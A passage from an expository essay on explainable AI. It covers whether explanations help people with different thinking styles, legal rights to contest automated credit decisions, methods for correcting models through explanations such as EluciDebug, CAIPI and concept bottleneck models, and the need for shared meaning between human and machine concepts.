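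The AI in these experiments was always right, so they don't show what people would learn from a wrong explanation. Participants also took the test within minutes. The explanation-only screen drew more attention to the explanation, whereas arrows in the other designs pointed to the answer.

People with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking, learned more from explanations without recommendations than people with a low need for it. In the two runs combined, the 207 people in the high group scored 0.39 for learning and the 229 in the low group scored 0.26. A difference this large would arise by chance alone about 2 times in 100. But the researchers also compared the groups under both kinds of feedback and found no significant difference. With three comparisons, the chance of getting at least one such result by chance alone is about 6 in 100.

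### Experiments that found no difference

Cau and Spano looked for the same pattern in lending. Their 288 participants each decided on eight loan applications with no AI, with an AI's prediction and confidence, or with those plus one of four kinds of explanation. The AI was right on five of the eight. Among people who saw explanations, those with high and low need for cognition were about equally accurate and found the task about equally difficult.

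The group keener to think had 1.03 times the odds of making a right decision, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.85 to 1.25. People were right about half the time, so this rules out an advantage of much more than five percentage points. Both groups had explanations, so the comparison doesn't show how much each gained from them. The keener group could have gained more if it would have done worse than the other group without explanations, but that seems unlikely.

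The less keen group also surprised the researchers, who had expected them to rely on the AI's prediction and neglect the explanation. Both groups ranked the applicant's details as most important to their decision, the explanation second, and the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy last. These rankings are self-reported, and people may have overstated how much they used the explanations.

The AI's confidence had a much clearer effect on load than the trait did. When the AI was confident, people found an application easier, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and followed its advice more. Two of the confident predictions were wrong, but people rejected them only 27 and 15 per cent of the time and rated these cases about as easy as those where a confident prediction was right. A low load may therefore mean that people have stopped checking, not that an explanation has made checking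 easier.

Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that need for cognition would change the effect of the highlighted path in their largest mazes. They found no clear sign of this, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule it out. In an exploratory analysis of medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path made less difference to keener thinkers, the reverse of the result for explanations without recommendations. This could be because keen thinkers check the route anyway, while others check it only when the highlighted path makes checking easy.

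### Effort, difficulty or chance

Perhaps need for cognition matters only when a design requires effort. In the loan experiment, the explanation was on the screen from the start and people could ignore it, whereas the forcing designs and the explanations without recommendations required some thought. Cau and Spano also describe two studies of music recommendations by Millecamp and colleagues. In the earlier one, users had to open the explanations themselves, and doing so raised confidence among people with low need for cognition and lowered it among people with high need for cognition. The difference disappeared when the explanations were always visible. But Cau and Spano cite two 2024 studies by Buçinca's group in which need for cognition didn't reliably predict accuracy, learning or reliance, even with designs meant to make people think.

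Another possibility is that the loan and maze tasks were too hard for the trait to matter. This is plausible for the loans, because people had little experience of lending and did about as well as chance, so thinking harder may not have helped anyone. It is less convincing for the mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that nearly everyone overrelies on the machine in the largest mazes, but the highlighted path reduced overreliance there, so people's behaviour could still vary.

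The early effects may also have been due to chance. The difference in the carbohydrate experiment is well within its margin of error, and the one in the learning experiment is only moderately strong. The timing of the questionnaire that measured the trait is another weakness. Buçinca and colleagues gave it halfway through the task, and Gajos and Mamykina gave it at the end, after people had seen which of their answers were right. People who have just done well may be more inclined to agree that thinking is fun. Cau and Spano, who found no difference, gave it beforehand. But timing can't fully explain the differing results, since the maze participants also answered at the end.

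The simplest explanation for the results is chance, or an effect too small for these experiments to measure. It is still worth testing whether need for cognition matters only under demanding designs, because that idea makes a clear prediction. Researchers could measure need for cognition, then randomly assign people to see explanations or not, with or without forcing. They should also test numeracy and working memory, since people who enjoy thinking may do better because they are better at it. Using the full scores would be more informative than splitting people into halves, which treats two people just above and below the middle as different types.

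In a larger survey, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025, *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*) asked 698 people to imagine receiving an automated decision, such as a loan refusal or a diagnosis, and to rank six explanations of it. They also recorded people's decision-making style, such as rational or intuitive, and how demanding they found each explanation. Overall, people preferred the complete explanation, which listed all the causes, but for the loan refusal they preferred a counterfactual or a comparison with a successful applicant. Preferences also varied with how demanding people found the explanations and how engaged they felt. Because the survey measured preferences, it doesn't settle which explanations help which people. Those who prefer a complete list may not read it, and the alien puzzles suggest that longer explanations take more time to use.

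### Who gains from demanding designs

Buçinca and colleagues, like Gajos and Mamykina, worry about what public-health researchers call intervention-generated inequality, which arises when a measure mostly helps people who were already better off. In the carbohydrate experiment, the half of participants who were keener to think got the whole decision right 44 per cent of the time when they saw explanations immediately, compared with 25 per cent for the other half. With cognitive forcing, the figures were 43 and 21 per cent. The gap grew by three percentage points, but neither half's change was distinguishable from chance.

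A design can widen the gap between groups without leaving either worse off. With explanations alone, the less keen group had a learning score of 0.26, well above the average of 0.14 for participants in the first run who saw a verdict without an explanation. Withholding the design to keep the groups equal would probably leave both knowing less about food.

The inequality would matter more in lending, where a mistake that the officer misses harms the applicant. If a demanding design helped only officers who like to think hard, an applicant's chances would depend more on which officer reviewed the file. A bank could make explanations easier to check, as the highlighted path did in the mazes. This would help officers who lack time or skill as well as those who dislike the effort.

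Buçinca and colleagues suggest stricter forcing for people with low need for cognition, who didn't mind the forcing designs. The half with high need for cognition trusted and liked those designs less than explanations shown at once. But a bank that followed this advice would have to give its staff a personality questionnaire and treat them differently based on the results, and the evidence that the trait matters is too weak to justify that. Buçinca and colleagues also propose forcing people to think only when it is likely to improve the decision, which they would predict from the AI's uncertainty and the person's need for cognition. A bank could leave out the trait and make officers think first whenever the AI's uncertainty is high, though this would miss the AI's high-confidence errors.

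## How people correct a machine through its explanations

A loan officer who stops to think may catch a bad recommendation, but the system will make the same mistake with the next similar applicant. Suppose a bank's model judges income by the latest monthly payslip, and so underestimates the income of ski instructors who apply in summer. An officer who notices this can override the recommendation and approve one instructor. An instructor who is refused can contest the decision by showing the bank a year of payslips. The bank can also repair the model, for instance by giving it yearly income, so that it stops refusing ski instructors for this reason.

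People call all of these acts correction, but each needs something different from an explanation. To override an answer, the officer only has to see that it is wrong. To contest a decision, the instructor has to know which facts affected it and then persuade somebody at the bank. Repairing the model changes its answers for people whose cases nobody has looked at yet, so it requires a faithful explanation and a person who draws the right general lesson from it.

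### Contesting a decision

In February 2025 the European Union's highest court ruled on what a company must explain to someone who wants to contest an automated decision. The case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), began when a mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk, but the score and other information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The agency also told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

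The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitled a woman to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The main purpose of this right is to let people contest automated decisions. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies it, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different, which is a counterfactual explanation.

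The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation, but a customer may be unable to check whether the company has given one. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the values it had assigned to the customer, and a year of scores calculated by the same rule. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, describes a different safeguard. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much of it the customer may see.

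The GDPR right concerns decisions that a machine makes alone, but Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person bases on a high-risk system's output. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, if such a decision seriously affects someone, the organisation using the system must explain the main elements of the decision and the system's part in it. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right.

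Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, but it didn't move Article 86. The article's practical reach is less clear, because the postponed rules include the one that classifies these systems as high-risk. The Act will cover private companies' older systems only if their design changes significantly after the postponed rules take effect. An applicant refused credit because of an older model's output may therefore have to rely on the GDPR.

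### Editing the words an email sorter uses

A successful challenge gets one person a new decision but may leave the model unchanged. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods that let people change the model itself, and identifies explanatory debugging as the first framework to use explanations explicitly for this purpose. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) built explanatory debugging into a program called EluciDebug and tested it in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*.

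EluciDebug sorts messages into folders with a naive Bayes classifier. This kind of classifier compares how often each word has appeared in each folder, multiplies the ratios together, and adjusts for the sizes of the folders. The screen shows which words in a message counted, how strongly, and how much the folder sizes contributed. Users can drag a bar to change a word's importance, add a word the program has ignored, or delete a word it uses. The program then recalculates its predictions and shows which have changed. Users can undo any edit.

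A small example shows how this differs from correcting a label. Suppose the hockey and baseball folders are the same size. "Goalie" has appeared three times in the hockey folder and once in the baseball folder. "University" has appeared once in hockey and six times in baseball, only because several baseball fans have it in their email signatures. A new message about hockey contains both words. The program calculates the odds that it is about hockey as 3/1 × 1/6 = 0.5, a probability of 33 per cent, so it wrongly files the message under baseball.

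The user can either tell the program that the message belongs under hockey, which adds one to the hockey count of each word, or delete "university". The table does not account for the small change in folder size.

| | Chance of hockey for this message | Chance of hockey for a message whose only clue is "university" |
|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 33% | 14% |
| After relabelling the message | 57% | 25% |
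| After deleting "university" | 75% | 50% |

Both corrections fix this message, but the relabelled program still treats "university" as a sign of baseball. To balance the counts, the user would have to find and label five hockey messages that contain the word. Deleting the word takes one action if the explanation has shown the user that it matters.

To test EluciDebug, Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people half an hour to improve a program that sorted messages about hockey and baseball. One group used EluciDebug, and the other used a version without explanations, in which people could only label messages. The F1 score in the table measures accuracy from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed messages and wrongly included ones.

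| Average per person | Labels only | EluciDebug |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Words added, deleted or reweighted | not possible | 61 |
| Final F1 score | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Score on a test of understanding | 10.4 | 15.8 |

People with EluciDebug got a better classifier with about a quarter as many labels as the other group, and their understanding score was 52 per cent higher. Both groups had the same amount of time, so this is a fair test of which tool to give someone. It doesn't show how much the explanations contributed, because the EluciDebug group could also edit words. People who could edit words without seeing explanations might have done nearly as well, since most adults can list words associated with hockey or baseball.

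The task also suited the method unusually well. A naive Bayes classifier uses word counts, so its explanations were faithful, and the words were few enough to fit on a screen. Kulesza's group wanted explanations to be complete but not overwhelming, and Teso and colleagues acknowledge a tension among such principles. In a network with millions of weights, no single weight corresponds to "university", so people need another way to stop the model from using that word.

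### Marking what should not matter

Teso and Kersting (2019) proposed a method called CAIPI in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*. It turns a person's objection to a model's explanation into new training cases, so it works with almost any model that learns from examples.

1. The machine picks a case that it expects to learn from, usually one it is unsure about.
2. It predicts the answer and shows a feature attribution for the prediction.
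3. The person gives the right answer. If the machine was right for a bad reason, the person also marks the features that should not have counted.
4. The program makes copies of the case in which the marked features vary but the answer stays the same.
5. The machine trains on the enlarged set of cases, and the loop starts again.

In ordinary active learning, a machine chooses cases for people to label, but it doesn't explain its answers, and people don't mark parts of the input. A person who saw only the correct answer "pneumonia" for an X-ray would confirm it and never learn that the machine had relied on a metal marker that one hospital places in the corner of its images. If the screen also shows an attribution, which highlights the parts of the image the machine relied on, the person can mark the corner as irrelevant. The program then makes copies of the X-ray with the marker erased or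 replaced, all labeled "pneumonia".

How well this works depends on which cases people mark. Suppose the machine is trained on 100 X-rays, and one hospital's marker is common on the X-rays of patients with pneumonia because most of those patients come from that hospital.

| Training set | Pneumonia, with marker | Pneumonia, no marker | Healthy, with marker | Healthy, no marker | Pneumonia among those with marker | Pneumonia among those without |
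|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 10% |
| Plus 40 pneumonia copies without the marker | 45 | 45 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 50% |
| Plus 40 healthy copies with the marker | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 50% | 50% |

Adding copies of the pneumonia cases alone only partly fixes the problem, because the marker still predicts pneumonia in the enlarged training set. The marker stops being useful for prediction only once the program also adds it to healthy X-rays. A person may not think to ask for this, because the machine's bad reason for calling an X-ray healthy is that the marker is absent, and a heatmap has nothing obvious to highlight.

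Teso and Kersting used simulated corrections to test how CAIPI affects accuracy. A program that already knew which features were irrelevant marked them without mistakes. The test shows that a model can learn from accurate corrections, but it doesn't show that people will provide them.

### A penalty for the wrong reasons

Instead of adding cases, a programmer can change the loss, the number that training reduces by adjusting a neural network's weights. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) added a term to the loss that grows when the network relies on features a person has marked. Schwalbe and Finzel's definition of correctability includes both routes, changing the data (by adding cases) and constraining the learning (by changing the loss).

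loss = −Σ log(probability of the right answer) + λ₁ Σ (mark × slope)² + λ₂ Σ (weight)²

The "right answers" term is summed over all training cases and is small when the network gives the right answers a high probability. In the "right reasons" term, the mark is 1 for a feature that should not matter and 0 for any other. The slope is how fast the sum of the network's log probabilities over all possible answers changes as that feature changes. A feature adds to this term only if somebody has marked it and the network responds to it. The last term discourages large weights. The multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the "right reasons" term and the last term count.

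Take a very simple network that looks at two features of an X-ray, a shadow on the lung and the marker in the corner. It calculates a score of w₁ × shadow + w₂ × marker and turns the score into a probability of pneumonia. One patient has pneumonia, and both features equal 1. For two possible answers, the slope for a feature works out as its weight times (1 − 2 × probability of pneumonia). With λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 0.01 and a mark on the corner, these are the losses for three versions of the network:

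| Weights (shadow, marker) | Probability of pneumonia | Right answers | Right reasons | Size of weights | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.580 | 0.020 | 0.727 |
| 2, 0 | 88% | 0.127 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.167 |
| 0, 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

The network that uses both the shadow and the marker gives the same answer as the one that uses only the shadow, so no label for this X-ray could distinguish them. Without the middle term, training would favor the network that uses both, because it has two small weights instead of one larger one, which gives it a loss of 0.147 instead of 0.167. With the penalty included, the network that uses only the shadow has the lower loss.

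The table also shows a danger in setting λ₁ too high. The network that has learned nothing has a lower loss than the one that uses the marker. That does no harm here, because a network that uses the shadow has a lower loss than either. But if the shadow were too faint to detect, the penalty would push the network towards guessing, because a mark only shows which part of the image to ignore.

The penalty also gives training little help from the marks on cases where the network is most undecided, because the slope is zero when the network puts the probability at exactly 50 per cent, however much it relies on the marker.

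A wrong mark does more damage than a missing one. If the person marks the lung by mistake, the network with the lowest loss in this example (0.167) has weights of 0 and 2, so it ignores the shadow and diagnoses pneumonia from the marker alone.

### Correcting a concept

A person who marks part of a picture selects a patch of pixels, but usually objects to something more general, such as the use of a hospital's marker to diagnose patients. Concept bottleneck models let people make corrections in words they already use. Such a model first estimates from the input how likely each of several named concepts is to be present, then calculates its answer from those estimates. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) states the condition that makes this attractive: once the concepts are known, the rest of the input carries no more information about the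 answer. If a model meets this condition, a person who corrects the concepts has corrected everything the answer depends on.

Consider a model that tells ring-billed gulls from herring gulls. Adult ring-billed gulls have a black ring around the bill and yellow legs, while adult herring gulls have pink legs and no ring. The second step calculates a score:

score = 4 × (black ring) + 2 × (yellow legs) − 3.5

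A positive score means a ring-billed gull is more likely. In one photograph the bill is partly in shade, so the model estimates only a 0.3 probability of a ring and classifies the bird as a herring gull. A birdwatcher who can make out the ring sets that concept to 1, which is called an intervention.

| What the birdwatcher does | Black ring | Yellow legs | Score | Chance of a ring-billed gull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
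| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Sets the ring to 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 91% |
| Sets the ring to 0.7, being unsure | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 75% |
| Sets the ring to 1 and wrongly sets the legs to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 62% |

A person who can't confidently override a machine's final answer may still be able to correct a step leading to it. For example, a birdwatcher who doesn't know the species may be able to correct the machine about a ring on the bill, if they know what one looks like.

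Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and tested it on bird photographs and knee X-rays. The knee model estimated features such as bone spurs and then graded the severity of arthritis. When the researchers replaced its estimates of two features with the recorded values, its typical error fell from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

The corrections in that test came from the dataset, not from a radiologist. For the birds, the researchers had also made the concept labels the same for all photographs of a species. Real users disagree with one another and are often unsure. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Barker and colleagues (2023) therefore asked people how certain they were about the features of birds in photographs. They found weaknesses in how existing models handled uncertain interventions, and evidence that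 training on uncertain labels may help.

An intervention by itself fixes only one answer, and the next gull with a shaded bill will cause the same mistake. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) adds a memory that stores past interventions and reapplies them to similar cases. A person can also repair the second step directly. If the model used a concept for "water in the background" to identify gulls, setting that concept's weight to zero would remove its influence from every later answer.

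People can similarly intervene on a language model's reasoning trace. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes Hippo, a program that displays the trace as a tree of topics, which users can inspect and change while the model is still working. In a study with 16 people, users could quickly spot and interrupt mistaken reasoning and steer the model towards answers that suited them. This method too corrects one answer at a time. It also relies on the answer depending on the trace, which is true by design in a bottleneck model but may not be true in a language model.

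### Faults that nobody was looking for

All of these methods require a person to notice the fault first. In an encouraging experiment from their 2016 paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed some of its answers to 27 graduate students. Before seeing any explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible clue, and 10 trusted the classifier. After seeing them, 25 mentioned snow and only 3 trusted it.

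Snow is easy to see and name, and the examples included a husky on snow that the classifier had called a wolf. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added an irrelevant feature to pictures, trained image classifiers that verifiably relied on it, and tested whether feature attributions, concept-based explanations or lists of influential training examples would reveal the fault to a user who didn't know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially when the added feature had no visible outline, as with a blurred background. A highlight spread across a blurred background looks much like any other untidy heatmap.

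The attributions also sometimes pointed to an irrelevant feature that the model did not use. Such false alarms can be common even if the method seems good. Suppose 10 of 100 models rely on a hospital's marker, and the heatmap highlights it for 8 of those 10 but also for 27 of the other 90. Only 8 of the 35 alarms are real, and someone who acts on all of them will spend most of their effort repairing faults that don't exist.

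### Feedback that makes a model worse

People without technical training can repair a classifier when its fault is easy to see. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to improve one that distinguished newsgroup messages about Christianity from those about atheism. The workers used explanations to find and delete words that had nothing to do with religion. After three rounds, which took less than 11 minutes in total, the classifier was much more accurate on web pages from outside the original collection. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) obtained a similar result with neural networks in *FIND*. They showed crowd workers word clouds of the terms that parts of a network responded to, then disabled the parts that the workers judged irrelevant. This improved classifiers that had learned from biased or unbalanced data.

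*Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019) found no such benefit. People chose which words a program should use to judge whether a review was positive or negative, and could see the effect of their choices as they worked. On average, their changes did not improve the program, and could make it worse on new reviews. Wu and colleagues blame overfitting, meaning that people fixed the mistakes in front of them with edits that didn't work for other reviews.

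A likely reason for the conflict is that only the religion classifier had a glaring fault. Most people can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. They are much worse at judging whether "long" counts for or against a film, and a program trained on enough reviews will estimate that better than they can. EluciDebug's users were probably well placed to correct their program, because it had been trained on few messages and they knew both sports. An explanation seems most useful for repair when the person knows something the training data doesn't contain.

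Explanations can also influence the person correcting the machine. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (Ghai, 2023) describes an experiment in which crowd workers taught a model to predict people's incomes. Some workers saw only the case to be labelled, while others also saw the model's prediction, with or without an explanation. Explanations helped workers adjust their trust to the quality of the model and led them to give richer feedback. But *Explainable Active Learning*, the 2020 paper in which Ghai, Liao and colleagues first published the experiment, also reports that explanations added to workers' mental workload and that workers tended to anchor on the model's judgement. Anchoring can reinforce the model's errors, because a worker who accepts a wrong prediction and submits it as a label trains the model to repeat it.

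Workload matters because one repair may take dozens of judgements. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes a study in which people taught a robot that kept asking them questions. The robot used examples efficiently, but its teachers found the constant questions annoying. A program that asks only about its most uncertain cases may be particularly tiring, since people often find those cases hard too.

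Showing people a system's faults can also make them think less of it, particularly if they can't do anything about the faults. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) tested this in two experiments, one with a weaker model and one with a stronger one. With the weaker model, explanations frustrated people who couldn't give feedback. The results with the stronger model suggested that designers shouldn't ask for detailed feedback without showing an explanation. People expected the model to improve whether or not they had given it feedback, so a system that never learns from its users will disappoint them.

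In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust and Impressions of Model Accuracy* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), people who corrected a system trusted it less and thought it less accurate than people who only watched it. Searching for errors probably makes them more memorable. Lower trust is reasonable if the system is poor, but here it didn't recover even when the system improved in response to the corrections. Two of the principles behind EluciDebug address this problem: the program should always act on feedback, and it should show people what their feedback has changed.

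### Explanations or more labels

Marking explanations takes time that people could spend labelling more examples. Teso and colleagues argue that a few explanations are often worth many labels. In *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (Hancock, Varma and colleagues, 2018), people wrote a sentence on why they had chosen each label, and a program turned the sentences into rules that could label thousands more examples. They reached comparable accuracy 5 to 100 times faster than with labels alone. But they were explaining their own answers, so they didn't have to spend time reading a machine's explanation, judging whether it was faithful and finding the fault in it.

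If correcting an explanation takes three times as long as giving a label, it has to improve the model more than three extra labels would. Whether it does depends mainly on where those labels would come from. In the X-ray example, 90 per cent of the pictures with a marker show pneumonia. A thousand more labelled pictures from the same hospitals would have the same pattern and reinforce the model's reliance on the marker. Marking the corner as irrelevant could help more than all of them. A few hundred pictures from hospitals that don't use markers might fix the fault just as well, without anybody having to discover it.

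Labels also have an advantage when people know the answer but can't say why. An experienced birdwatcher may recognise a gull from the way it stands, but have no feature to mark or concept to change. If the birdwatcher has to give a reason anyway, the model may learn a worse rule than it would from the label alone. But someone who can't make a diagnosis and knows that a feature is irrelevant, such as the technician who places the markers, can correct the model without being able to provide a label.

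A repair through explanations still needs some new labelled examples to check whether it worked. The heatmap may stop highlighting the corner even though the model still uses the marker, or the model may now use another shortcut, such as the type of scanner. A hospital should therefore test the repaired model on X-rays from elsewhere. The repaired model could well score lower than the faulty one on the original hospitals' X-rays, where the marker does predict pneumonia.

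## Why correction needs shared meaning

The applicant who scored 4 learns from the bank that two missed payments lowered the score by six points. The applicant is surprised, because both payments reached the bank, each a day late. To the applicant, a missed payment is one that never arrives, but the bank's system counts any payment that hasn't arrived by its due date as missed. The applicant truthfully reports having missed none, the officer changes the number of missed payments from two to zero, and the score rises from 4 to 10.

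Both sides have read the explanation correctly by their own definitions of "missed". The formula did subtract six points for two late payments, which the system counts as missed, and the applicant is right that no payments were missed in the ordinary sense. But a count of zero is wrong under the system's definition. Suppose the bank chose the weight of −3 by studying past borrowers, and counted their late payments as missed too. Then the borrowers with a count of zero had paid everything on time, and the correction wrongly groups this applicant with them.

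A score of 10 is therefore too high, though 4 may be too low. Suppose half of the payments that the bank records as missed came late and half never came. If the bank counted the two kinds separately, a late payment should lower the score by two points and an unpaid one by four, so the weight of −3 is an average. The table compares the applicant with another who is identical except for an income of 20,000.

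| Income | Two missed payments | Corrected to zero | Late payments counted separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 4 (refused) | 10 (approved) | 6 (approved) |
| 20,000 | 2 (refused) | 8 (approved) | 4 (refused) |

The correction happens to give the first applicant the right decision, but it gives the second the wrong one. To fix the fault, the bank would have to record late payments separately and work out a new weight for each kind.

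### What has to be shared

A person and a machine share meaning when a word or concept refers to the same thing for both, closely enough for the task. The machine doesn't have to understand anything, since a value's meaning in a machine is what the value tracks and how the machine uses it. Teso and colleagues think agreement on what explanations mean may be the most critical requirement for correcting machines through them, and they add that this meaning is often unclear to begin with.

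Shared meaning is different from common ground, which is what people in a conversation take to be known to all of them. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described in 1991 how people establish common ground. The applicant and the officer have it, since both know which loan and which two payments they are discussing, and each knows that the other knows, but they can still mean different things by "missed". Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025), in *Alignment Games*, make the same point about people who work together on a design. Shared meaning can also exist without common ground, as when "20 degrees" on a thermometer means the same as it does to the owner, although the thermometer cannot represent what the owner knows.

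Faithfulness is also separate from shared meaning. It concerns the relation between an explanation and the machine, while shared meaning concerns the relation between the explanation's concepts and the person's. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, note that either can hold without the other. The bank's explanation about missed payments is faithful, but "missed" has a different meaning for the applicant than it has in the system. The false letter about the sum requested was unfaithful, although everyone meant the same thing by the sum.

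Shared meaning is different from agreement on values. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values. In their example, an adult and a young child divide juice between a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one. The child doesn't yet have the concept of volume and thinks the taller glass holds more, so both may want equal shares and still disagree about which shares are equal. People can also share concepts and disagree about values. The bank and the applicant could agree on exactly which payments were late and still dispute whether one day's delay should justify refusing a loan, but they can only have that dispute if they are talking about the same payments.

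### A formal condition

Marconato and colleagues express this idea mathematically. They imagine a person with a knob for each of their concepts, such as the colour and shape of an object. The person turns a knob and watches which of the machine's values change. If one value changes only when they turn the colour knob, they can safely call it "colour".

Write H for the person's concepts and M for the machine's. The condition is that every machine concept used in explanations has the form

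Mⱼ = μⱼ(Hᵢ, Nⱼ)

Here Hᵢ is the one human concept that corresponds to the machine concept Mⱼ, μⱼ is the function that turns it into the machine's value, and Nⱼ is random noise. The function must meet two requirements:

1. As long as Hᵢ stays fixed, Mⱼ doesn't change, even if someone forcibly changes all the other human concepts.
2. As Hᵢ rises, the average value of Mⱼ either always rises or always falls.

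The bank's system fails the first requirement. The applicant has two concepts, payments that never came (H₁) and payments that came late (H₂), while the system has only their sum, M = H₁ + H₂. For this applicant H₁ is 0 and H₂ is 2, so M is 2. If both payments had come on time, M would have been 0 and H₁ would still have been 0. "Payments that never came" is therefore the wrong name for M. The applicant could easily learn a better one, such as "payments that weren't there on the due date".

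The second requirement rules out machine concepts that depend on a single human concept in a jumbled way. If a system coded one, two and three years in a job as 5, 1 and 8, the code would depend only on years in the job, but people would struggle to tell what a higher number meant.

The condition is still too weak for correction because it allows any scale and either direction. A system that records income in tens of thousands meets both requirements, but if an officer enters an income of 35,000 as 35 instead of 3.5, the formula adds 70 points instead of 7. Marconato and colleagues say that an application can tighten the second requirement. Anyone who types in values needs to know the scale and direction as well as the name.

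A model's concepts can have the wrong names even when all its answers are right. Barbiero and colleagues describe a model that classifies pictures of digits as even or odd, using concepts with Latin labels, including "unum" (one) and "nulla" (none). Given a zero, it sets "unum" to 1 and "nulla" to 0, then correctly answers "even". In this model, the labels mean the opposite of their English translations, but the answers are still correct because its second step treats "unum" as a sign of an even number. Barbiero and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut.

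Suppose someone who knows Latin sees a zero in the picture and what looks like a mistake in the model's concepts. They set "unum" to 0 and "nulla" to 1. The answer changes from "even" to "odd", so a sensible correction has made a right answer wrong. Fixing the problem requires checking which digit each concept responds to and swapping the labels. The problem can't be detected from the model's accuracy.

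Even correct names may not be enough if the concepts affect one another. Marconato and colleagues give the example of metal that changes colour when heated. A machine might have accurate values for both temperature and colour but no link between them. A person who raises the temperature value would expect the colour to change, but it would stay the same. Similarly, an applicant who gets "unemployed" corrected to "employed" may assume that the bank will also update the income on file. If the system doesn't link the two, it will assess the applicant as employed but with no income.

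### Values that carry other information

A concept can match its name on every test and still carry extra information, which is called concept leakage. Marconato and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with simple white shapes on a black background. A model learned to report each shape's form and size from fully labelled pictures with the shape in the centre. In the test pictures, the shapes were near the edges, and a second model had to work out whether each was closer to the top right or the bottom left corner, using only the first model's values for form and size. Those values should not have helped, but the second model did better than chance, so they must have carried some information about position.

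Marconato and colleagues define the amount of leakage as a difference between two predictors:

leakage = best average log-likelihood with the concepts − best average log-likelihood without them

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to the right answer. Suppose the two corners are equally common, and the form and size values let a predictor give one corner a probability of 70 per cent and be right 70 per cent of the time. With logarithms to base 2, its average log-likelihood is 0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3 = −0.88. A predictor without the concepts can only give each corner 50 per cent, for an average of −1. The leakage is the difference, 0.12 bits out of a possible 1 bit.

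Leakage matters for correction because a person who changes a value also changes any other information it carries. The gull model's score was 4 × (black ring) + 2 × (yellow legs) − 3.5. If the model had learned from photographs in which ring-billed gulls were mostly on lakes, it might estimate the ring at 0.9 for a bird on a lake but only 0.6 for one at sea, even when the ring is equally clear in both. With yellow legs at 0.9, the gull at sea gets a score of 0.7, or a 67 per cent chance of being ring-billed. A birdwatcher who can see the ring sets it to 1, which raises the chance to 91 per cent. She meant only to report what the bill looks like, but she also removed what the model had inferred from the sea.

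The usual check, comparing a model's concepts with human labels, would miss this because 0.6 and 0.9 both count as "ring present". Labelling every concept in the training data doesn't prevent leakage. Marconato and colleagues prove that concepts meeting their formal condition can't leak, but a developer has to test whether the condition holds, for example by changing the background of a photograph and checking that the value for the ring stays the same.

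### The argument and its limits

The case for shared meaning can now be set out in five steps.

1. To correct a machine through an explanation, a person changes something that the explanation names.
2. The person chooses the change according to what the name means to them.
3. The machine's new output depends on what the changed value means in the machine.
4. Where the two meanings differ, a value can be true for the person and false for the machine.
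5. An output calculated from a false value is right only by luck.

If all five hold, correction through explanations works reliably only where the meanings agree. This conclusion applies to editing a fact, setting a concept and marking a feature as irrelevant, but not to an officer overriding the machine's answer, because the machine then calculates nothing new.

One objection is that people can communicate without identical concepts. Rane and colleagues note that one person may think of a sweet red apple and another of a tart green one, and they can still talk about apples. Marconato and colleagues also accept that approximate agreement is enough, and add that it only has to cover the concepts and values that come up. If a machine explains whether apples are ripe, the person and the machine need to agree on "red" but may never need to agree on "blue".

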